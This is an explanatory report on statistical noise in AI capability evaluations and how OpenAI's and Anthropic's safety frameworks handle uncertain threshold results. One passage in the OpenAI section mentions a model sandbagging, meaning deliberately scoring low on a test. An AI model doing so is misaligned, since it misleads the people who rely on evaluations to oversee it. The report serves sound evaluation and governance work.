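# Chance results and danger thresholds in AI release decisions

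## How a test score becomes a release decision

A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out which dangerous abilities an AI company will look for in its most advanced models, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write their own. The research organisation METR, which introduced the idea, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

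The frameworks deal with a short list of very large harms. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. METR found that the most common worries are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. For each of these, the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place before going further if a model turns out to have a certain ability.

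Developers find out what a model can do mostly by testing it, and any test has a limited number of tasks, so the score depends partly on luck. A model whose ability is close to the danger level, whether slightly below or slightly past it, can therefore score on the wrong side of the threshold.

### The threat and the threshold

Astra, a model that OpenAI tested in the summer of 2026, is a good one to follow through the process.

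The work starts before the model exists, with a threat scenario: an account, drawn up with specialists, of how somebody could use AI to do great harm. Analysts may begin with a catastrophe and work back to what an AI system would have to contribute, or begin with an ability and ask who might misuse it. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a single actor who uses a model to find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software, and so breaks into military or industrial systems or into OpenAI's own infrastructure. (In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.)

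The developer uses the scenario to set a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make the scenario a serious possibility. OpenAI sets two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly worsens a known kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model equipped with tools is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

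That description contains no numbers, and nobody can tell from it how many tasks a model has to solve, or on which test.

Setting a limit on risk itself would be more direct. US aviation regulators, for example, say that the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the main basis for a decision. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The computing power used to train a model is easier to measure than risk or capability, and a developer knows it early, but they would use it only as a first filter because it is such a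 rough guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes a similar view, and nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison use capability thresholds. These thresholds use a model's capability as a proxy for its risk, and the next step adds a second proxy.

### The test and the score line

A developer can't let a new model attack a real power grid to see whether it brings the grid down, so it uses proxy tests, with tasks that resemble parts of the threat closely enough for success to count as evidence. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Many of the company's tests run automatically so that testing can keep up with its frequent model releases.

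Each automated test has a performance level, fixed in advance, that OpenAI takes as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI calls this level an indicative threshold. This report calls it the score line, and calls a measured score at or above it a crossing.

A score can misrepresent whether a model has reached the capability threshold for two reasons. The tasks may be bad proxies, too easy or too unlike a real attack, in which case even a perfectly measured score misleads. Or the tasks may be good proxies, but the particular selection happened to suit the model, or the model happened to find the right approach that day. Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces the second problem but not the first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) asks testers to address both by using tests that measure what they are meant to measure and accounting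 for statistical uncertainty in the analysis. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) suggests testing both at the dangerous level and within some margin of it, so that testers can see how a model is progressing towards it.

### The judgement and the response

At OpenAI, test scores are reviewed before a decision is made, even when a score has crossed its line. Staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which also considers how sound the tests were. The group can find that the model has reached the capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below their lines, it may find that the model has not reached the threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which means gathering slower and more expensive evidence, such as probing by human experts, studies in a biology laboratory or an assessment by outsiders.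 OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation. Google DeepMind (2025) has a similar process, in which a broader assessment builds on early-warning tests.

Astra's worrying results came in over a few days at the start of August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the results and the opinions of experts had led it to conclude, the night before, that it could not rule out Critical ability. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the company was pausing work and slowing the model down. By OpenAI's account, it used the next 25 days to gather more evidence and run more tests. On 1 September, it stated in *Path to Astra* that Astra meets the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and needs stronger safeguards.

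Evidence about a model's capabilities comes in degrees, but the developer must decide yes or no whether the model reaches a danger threshold. GPT-5.6, an earlier family of models, was placed one level below Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI explains in the family's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) that two of the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of attacks but could not carry out a whole attack on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the findings of a single round of assessment in November 2026, which rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity but only Astra High in AI self-improvement. A model reaches that High threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Two models could easily be close together on such a scale but on opposite sides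 of the threshold.

Testers also have little time to look closely. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October, reported preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI released the model four days later. The testing did lead OpenAI to replace an early variant that rarely refused a certain kind of dangerous request with one that refused every time. But eighteen days left little time to repeat tests, especially since the model changed during that period.

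### What luck does to a single score

A made-up example shows how large the effect of luck can be. Suppose a test for some dangerous ability has 100 independent pass-or-fail tasks, meaning that luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another. The developer sets the score line at 60% and tests two models. Model A has a true score of 55% and model B has a true score of 65%. The developer's experts consider A's level of ability tolerable and B's dangerous.

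A model's true score is the average it would get over unlimited tasks of the same kind and unlimited attempts. The developer can't observe this score, so they estimate it by measuring the model's score on 100 tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured and true scores due to random variation. For pass-or-fail tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true score and n is the number of tasks. The standard error for A is √(0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 5 percentage points, and for B it is about 4.8.

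With 100 tasks, the possible scores closely follow a bell curve centered on the true score (the normal approximation). The score line is 5 points above A's true score, which is almost exactly one standard error. About 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard error above its center, so A crosses the line about 16% of the time. B's true score is 5 points above the line, slightly more than one of B's standard errors, so B falls short about 15% of the time.

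| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True score | 55% | 65% |
| Standard error | 5.0 points | 4.8 points |
| Chance of scoring 60% or more | 16% (false alarm) | 85% (power) |
| Chance of scoring below 60% | 84% | 15% (miss) |

(An exact count, which allows for the fact that a model can't solve half a task, gives about 18% for A's crossing and 12.5% for B's falling short. The approximation is good enough here and much easier to work with.)

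A false alarm is when a model crosses the line but its true score is below it. A miss is when a model scores below the line but its true score is above it. Power is the probability that a test detects an ability of a stated size that a model has, so this test has 85% power to detect a model like B.

Factories have the same problem when they approve a production process by comparing a measured quality index with a fixed cutoff. *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (2026) defines the same two errors for that setting and finds them most sensitive to chance near the cutoff. A high score favors approving a process but counts against releasing an AI model, so scoring above the cutoff by chance lets a poor process through but may hold back a tolerable model. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026)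 points out that the measured index is random, so the decision is random too. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) shows that, in the limiting case, a process exactly at the cutoff passes about half the time. An AI model with a true score of exactly 60% would likewise cross its threshold about half the time, even on a longer test.

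A developer who has only the measured score can at least state how uncertain it is, usually with a 95% confidence interval. This is a range around the measured score, calculated by a method that captures the true score in 95% of tests. In this example, a model that scores 63% has an interval of about 53.5% to 72.5%, which contains both A's true score and B's.

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least that extreme when the true value equals some reference value. By convention, "rarely" means less than 5% of the time. If the reference is the 60% score line, a model with a true score of exactly 60% would score about 68% or more only 5% of the time, so a score of 63% crosses the line but is not significantly above it. If a developer acted only on significant crossings, model A would cause a false alarm less than 1% of the time, but the power to detect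 model B would drop from 85% to about 26%. With the same 100 tasks, a stricter rule causes fewer false alarms but more misses.

A test's power to detect a behavior depends on the number of prompts and how often the behavior occurs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates this for tests that try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a model produces such output once in a thousand prompts, StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 prompts, will miss it 73% of the time (0.999^313 ≈ 0.73). Getting that figure below 5% takes at least 2,995 prompts, and the longest of the eight test sets in the comparison has 2,100. If the rate is one in a hundred, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, a tester can put the rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. These tests measure whether a model will do harm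 rather than what it is able to do, but the same arithmetic applies to an ability that a model shows only once in many attempts.

OpenAI writes that it wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall, also called power, is the share of dangerous models that the test catches. Precision is the share of crossings that come from dangerous models, and it depends on both the test and which models developers run it on. If models like A and models like B are equally common, about 84% of crossings come from models like B. If there are nine models like A for every one like B, the figure is under 40% with the same test.

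Suppose the developer runs the test once on a new model, which scores exactly 60%. Models like A and models like B each get that score a little under 5% of the time, so the score doesn't help the developer tell which kind it has.

It matters whether the model is like A or B, because the framework exists to catch models like B, while delaying and restricting a model like A is unnecessary and may hurt defenders, among others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells companies to weigh the benefits to defenders, because many of the skills that help an attacker also help whoever is protecting the system. In early 2025, the Forum still considered it an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. It is also unclear what a developer should do in the meantime, and whether A's lucky crossing should bring the same response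 as B's.

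## What company rules say about uncertain results

A model that scores exactly 60% in the example may be like A or like B, and the score doesn't show which. A written rule can still determine what the developer has to do by specifying who must prove what. If the developer has to add safeguards only after somebody shows that the model is dangerous, it can release the model without them when the result is uncertain. Under a rule-out standard, the developer has to add safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold, so an uncertain result requires them.

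With a test of 100 tasks, a score has to reach about 68%, as before, to show that a model is past the 60% line, and by the same arithmetic it has to be about 52% or lower to show that the model is short of it. For scores in between, a rule-out standard calls for safeguards and the other rule doesn't. Under a rule-out standard, the test would fail to clear model A about 73% of the time, even though the model's true score is an acceptable 55%. It would wrongly clear model B less than 1% of the time.

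### Anthropic's rule for doubt

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, contained an explicit rule-out standard. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. ASL-2 was then the baseline for all its models. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse, and against the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by criminals and other non-state attackers. To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that the model was "sufficiently below" the relevant capability thresholds. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and move the model to ASL-3, while running a follow-up assessment to check that the model didn't need ASL-4.

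The policy set out what Anthropic had to show:

- The company had mapped the most likely and most serious threats, and had left out none that carried a substantial risk.
- Its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and the results reflected the model's ability rather than a fault in the test.
- Researchers couldn't get dangerously useful results out of the model even with serious elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability by prompting, tools or further training. They had to try this on a version without the safety training that makes a model refuse.
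- The company had made an informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests.

A low score was therefore not enough. If the researchers had made little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, the case would be incomplete, and the model would move to ASL-3 even if it had not crossed any capability threshold.

Anthropic also meant its tests to give warning before a model reached a dangerous level of ability. This creates a safety margin, a gap between the test's cutoff score and the level thought dangerous, which absorbs some of the error in the test. For example, the lower of the policy's two thresholds for AI research was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours, the company would accept this as proof that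 it was below the threshold. A model that could do them might still be far from replacing a researcher, so success didn't trigger the full response. Instead, Anthropic would start testing for the threshold itself, and aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place by then.

The policy didn't specify how wide a safety margin should be. An earlier version had included a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic removed it in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine the buffer's size precisely.

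Two footnotes dealt with harder cases, one of which was a model "just barely below the threshold". The Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, could limit how much further the company trained such a model until ASL-3 safeguards were ready. This footnote is difficult to reconcile with the main rule, since a model barely below a threshold is hard to describe as sufficiently below it. The limit also doesn't protect against a score that is low by chance. Limiting training reduces the chance that a model will pass the threshold later, but model B has already passed it, despite its unlucky score of 59%.

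In the other footnote, Anthropic said it expected there might be "a substantial period" when it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but still couldn't rule out the risk, and so would choose to apply the stronger safeguards. This is a drawback of a rule-out standard, and Anthropic acknowledged it openly. The policy set no deadline for resolving the doubt and no procedure for lifting the safeguards if later tests were reassuring.

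As written, the policy also required the same response whether a model was proven to have a dangerous ability or tests had only failed to rule it out. If ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker interim measures, such as blocking certain responses or storing the weights on an isolated network, but only if these gave the same level of assurance. If interim measures were impossible, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, though it expected this to be rare.

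All of this applied only to models that Anthropic tested in full. The company first compared each new model with the last one it had tested comprehensively, and went further only if the new model was "notably more capable". That meant either six months of accumulated progress in elicitation or an improvement on automated tests as large as the company would expect from a fourfold increase in training compute. The officer could order a full assessment anyway. But unlike the rule-out standard, this first step required evidence that a model was more capable, so a model that scored badly by chance on the automated tests could avoid that standard for a while.

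### From ruling out to strong arguments

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer contains the promise to treat a model as past the threshold if it hasn't been cleared. The company writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a "strong argument" that the risk is low.

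The argument is about harm, which depends on safeguards as well as ability. One threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A developer whose model reaches it should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the company's products or by stealing the weights. For these weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. If the safeguards are good enough for model B, it hardly matters whether the model is A or B. Relying on safeguards therefore makes a noisy capability score less important, but it makes tests of the safeguards more important, and those can also be wrong.

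The amount of evidence needed to reach a threshold now depends on the danger. For sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily, the threshold is reached when the systems could plausibly carry it out. The argument about this risk can be fairly simple while the risk is "merely plausible", but it should meet a higher standard as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Version 2.2 mostly lacked this graded response to uncertainty.

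Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if the company determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress is dramatically accelerating. The acceleration test requires the rate of progress to double, but it only has to be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. This test can therefore be met while the cause is still in doubt, whereas doubt about whether the models could replace the researchers makes the first test harder to meet. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

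The duty to make a strong argument is also conditional. It is one of several recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone, because if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It does promise to require a strong argument, and to delay development if necessary, when it has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, that promise doesn't apply. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

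Under version 3.4, people can disagree about whether an argument is strong, just as they could disagree under version 2.2 about whether a model was "sufficiently" below a threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. The policy requires outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on its policy, can also request a review.

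### OpenAI's score lines

OpenAI kept its preset score thresholds but doesn't treat them as decisive. Its Safety Advisory Group makes what the Preparedness Framework calls a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

A score below a danger threshold doesn't prove that a model is safe. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to testing a model at its highest settings, with the best available tools, and in a version that almost never refuses. Even then, it treats the abilities found in any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in the real world, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

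This allowance covers weak elicitation but not luck, which can raise or lower a score. Model A's score of 60% is five points above what A would average with the same tools, so it is not a lower bound on A's true score.

A score above a test's cutoff doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. Similarly, someone who can't read a circuit diagram probably can't design a radio, but plenty of people who can read one couldn't either.

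As written, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not let one noisy score decide a release, because people judge whether a model is High or Critical. Every model the framework covers takes the automated tests, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group. Once OpenAI finds that a model is High or Critical, the safeguards for that level become mandatory. For a Critical model, the framework also calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified what those safeguards are.

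A crossing does change what those people are expected to do. The framework mentions clearing a model only when its scores stayed below the thresholds, so after a crossing the group's obvious choices are to accept that result or ask for a deep dive. But the framework's list of options is not exhaustive, and a deep dive can show that the crossing was misleading. The group can also order a deep dive when scores suggest that a model is nearing the Critical level, which gives it a way to catch a model like B after an unlucky score.

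OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no general standard for how much evidence is needed to rule out a dangerous capability. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal decision. If a model might be sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), one possible response is to use a conservative upper bound on what it would have scored. This is the closest the framework comes to a rule on which end of an uncertain range to use.

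OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* goes further, stating that "out of an abundance of caution" the company has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI used the same reasoning when it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. But that statement describes only what OpenAI has done and leaves it free to decide future cases one by one. Anthropic's version 2.2 was more binding because it said what would happen every time testing couldn't rule out that a model had passed a threshold.

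OpenAI gives this practice as an example of a safety margin. It wrote the companion document partly to meet the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin is meant to cover uncertainty in the assessment, among other things. OpenAI promises "appropriate" margins but doesn't specify their size. Google DeepMind instead allows some room for error by using early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

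The Preparedness Framework may soon change. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewriting was under way. The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment, rather than uncertain test scores. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorted results by the framework's categories and its High and Critical levels.

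### The dispute over discretion

When people make the decision, they can explain away a result that crosses a danger threshold. They may conclude that the tasks were too easy, that the answers had leaked into the training data, or that the model's method wouldn't work in a real attack. Any of these may be true, but a company that wants to release a product also has an incentive to accept them.

One complaint is that outsiders can't check this reasoning against anything fixed in advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 revision, notes that the document doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. The framework mentions score thresholds but doesn't publish them. OpenAI promises to disclose its tests and the reasons for its decision when it makes a major release. By then the decision has been made, and readers can't tell whether the company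 would have accepted the same reasons if the result had been the opposite.

Another complaint is about models that come close to a threshold. OpenAI's original framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the 2025 version has only High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents this as a simplification that ties each level to a specific commitment. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, accepts that one could call the lower levels non-functional, but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous different models were. With only two levels, a model just short of High gets no label, the same as a model far below it.

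Discretion can also lead a company to correct one kind of error more than the other. A crossing may delay a release, so the company has a reason to look harder for faults in a test that put a model over the threshold than in one that didn't. Suppose the developer in the example orders a deep dive after every crossing and at no other time. The extra work will often correct model A's lucky score, but it won't catch the 15% of tests in which model B falls short, because nobody rechecks those results. OpenAI's framework lets the group investigate models that are nearing the Critical level, which helps with this, but it doesn't require the group to do so.

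Anthropic makes the case for discretion in its record of changes to the policy. When it stopped relying on preset tests in October 2024, it argued that such tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them in advance. A company bound by last year's test might have to restrict a harmless model because of a flaw that everyone has since recognized, or release a dangerous one because the test measures the wrong skills. Discretion can also make a company more cautious. OpenAI's group is allowed to clear a model whose scores stayed below the danger thresholds, but it doesn't have to.

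Both companies have some checks on how they use this freedom. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process. These arrangements make it harder to dismiss a threshold crossing quietly, but executives make the final decision at both companies.

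There is a strong case for discretion when a test may be faulty, because nobody can list every possible fault in advance, but a much weaker one when a score may be due to chance. A developer knows how many tasks a test has before running it, and can estimate how far a score is likely to vary by chance. It could write down in advance what it will do if a score falls within that distance of the danger threshold, and still let its experts debate whether the tasks were any good.

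### The missing numbers

None of the Anthropic and OpenAI rules described here states an acceptable rate of false alarms or misses, a minimum number of tasks, or a confidence level for ruling out a dangerous ability. OpenAI aims for "high precision and high recall" but gives no figures. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's rules required "strong evidence" that a model lacked dangerous skills, and left the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to decide what counted as strong.

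The companies do use numbers in their rules. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy says that full testing and the decision that follows should ideally take about a month. Version 3.4 defines a competitive cost for automated research as one within a factor of five. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. These figures describe the danger or set the schedule, but none describes how wrong a test result might be.

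The rules on testing again are also about schedules. Version 2.2 required a new comprehensive assessment after a large enough gain in capability or six months of improvements in elicitation. The interval was originally three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The follow-up assessment that accompanied a move to ASL-3 checked whether the model had reached the next threshold, and didn't repeat the test that had caused the move. OpenAI's deep dives come closer to a retest because they are meant to check what the automated tests found. But a deep dive may consist of expert interviews or a laboratory study, and the Preparedness Framework doesn't require anyone to repeat the original test.

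## Where the noise in capability scores comes from

To set an acceptable rate of false alarms or misses, a developer has to know how much a score can vary by chance. For a pass-or-fail test with unrelated tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. With 20 tasks and a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or 11.2 points, so the interval is 50% plus or minus about 22 points. A model that passes half the tasks could plausibly have a true score of 30% or 70%.

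Developers do use tests this short. In the system card for GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI describes one with 20 research and engineering problems from its own work, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. A company can't easily find a thousand more problems like that. Because n is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many tasks. Getting to ±11 points would take 80 tasks, and getting to ±2 would take about 2,400.

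The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true score were certainly 0%. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 17%.

Even when the score is well away from 0% and 100%, the formula is accurate only if the tasks are independent and the grading is sound. Real tests often meet neither condition, and the interval is then usually too narrow.

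### The choice of tasks and the luck of each attempt

Much of the current method comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody sees. The model has some average score on each task, and any single attempt lands above or below that average. The variance of the test score (the square of its standard error) is then

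(variance of the average scores across tasks + average variance between attempts at the same task) / n.

The first term, task noise, arises because another draw of tasks might have been easier or harder. The second, attempt noise, arises because a model can solve a task on one try and fail it on the next.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with no attempt noise. Two models take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers every time. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would reproduce those scores exactly, but each model's score would vary across different sets of 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of 2 means very little.

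Running the same tasks again reduces attempt noise but not task noise. Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Attempt noise then makes up two thirds of the variance, so repeated attempts can't remove more than that. Trying every task K times multiplies the total variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two attempts per task remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and six remove five ninths.

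The standard error falls more slowly than the variance. In the 20-task example, the interval of ±22 points shrinks to about ±18 with two attempts per task and ±15.5 with four, and it stays above about ±13 however many attempts are made.

Reruns may help even less on real tests. Wang finds that the better models tend to solve a given question nearly always or nearly never, and fits a curve to this pattern. For a single model, the curve implies that about half the variance comes from the choice of questions, so reruns would never narrow the 20-task interval below about ±15.5. That share also depends on the test. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers 22 models on three public benchmarks. It describes two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%: word problems about small tables, and questions about whether arguments are logically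 valid. Models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the table problems, but their success varied more from problem to problem, so reruns would help less with that set.

Lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, can remove attempt noise, but Miller advises against it. Take a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of being right again varies evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. This removes the attempt noise but triples the task noise, leaving the total unchanged. Wang measured much the same thing on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Task noise was larger at a low temperature and attempt noise at a high one, with similar totals. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself,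 as in another of Miller's examples, where the average rises from 67% to 75%.

### Comparing two models is easier than comparing one with a line

Wang's main result seems to point the other way because it is about the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. Across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models, attempt noise was typically larger than task noise, which would make reruns very worthwhile. If the questions happen to be easy, both models benefit, and most of that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but the luck of each attempt doesn't cancel.

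HumanEval is a test with 164 programming problems. Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% on it must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analyst compares only their overall scores. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4.

A developer can use this method to compare a new model with its predecessor, as Anthropic did in the first step of its version 2.2 policy, but not to compare one model with a fixed threshold. With only one set of answers, the developer can't cancel out the effect of which questions happened to be on the test. The same test can therefore be good at showing that a model has improved but poor at showing whether it is above or below a threshold.

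Even very long tests leave some doubt about small gaps between models' scores. In *evalci*, a paper that introduces a statistics tool of that name, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed a published comparison of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 possible pairs, so a few gaps will look significant by luck, and Chandrahas applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were then not significant, while a gap of 1.5 points still was.

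Chandrahas had only each model's overall score, and reconstructed lists of right and wrong answers that matched it. This ruled out comparing models question by question, which would probably have been more sensitive, so three is best read as an upper limit. But few tests of dangerous abilities have close to 14,042 questions, and on a test of 100 tasks even a 10-point gap can be due to chance.

### Error bars that count only reruns

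A published interval may leave out task noise altogether. OpenAI calculates the intervals in its GPT-5 system card by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". If a model succeeds in all four attempts at a problem, every resample also contains four successes, so the problem adds nothing to the width of the interval.

Such an interval applies only to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test. NIST distinguishes this from generalized accuracy, which is how well the model would do on all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy is the true score as defined here, and it has the wider interval. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy matters more for a release decision, since an attacker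 won't restrict a model to the developer's test questions.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalyzed 22,198 trials of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test with 89 tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. The intervals on the test's leaderboard reflect only the variation between reruns of those tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), the intervals of all 16 pairs overlapped. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, but they do show that the ranking is less precise than it appeared. Messing advises readers to treat rerun-only intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

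### Tasks that come in groups

Test writers often base several questions on the same material. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get all the questions about it wrong, so a developer learns less from ten questions on one passage than from ten questions on ten passages.

Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error. The calculation adds a term to the usual variance for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the model scored above average on both questions or below average on both. These terms sum to roughly zero when scores within groups are unrelated, while each group counts as a single question if its scores always agree.

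Miller measured the difference with Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below is calculated from the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
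| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points | about 700 |

The correction triples the standard error on DROP and hardly changes it on RACE-H, so a developer has to calculate it for each test.

Tests of dangerous abilities have the same structure. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory work, has three questions on each of 52 procedures. For a model scoring near the test's score line of 36.4%, the usual formula gives an interval of about ±7.5 points if all 156 questions are independent. If the model always got all three questions on a procedure right or all three wrong, there would in effect be only 52 questions, and the interval would be ±13 points. The real interval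 is probably between these two.

Repeated attempts at the same task also form a group. For GPT-5, OpenAI ran simulated attacks on five computer networks, 30 times each. An analyst who used all 150 attempts as n in the formula would get an interval that is far too narrow, because the attempts cover only five networks. Repeating the attacks helps measure how reliably the model breaks into those five networks, but gives much less information about how it would do on a sixth.

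### Graders

Multiple-choice tests can be graded with an answer key, but tests of dangerous abilities often ask for long answers that a person or a model has to grade. OpenAI used one of its own models to grade long answers to its questions about biological threats, after checking the model's grades against those of a biosecurity expert.

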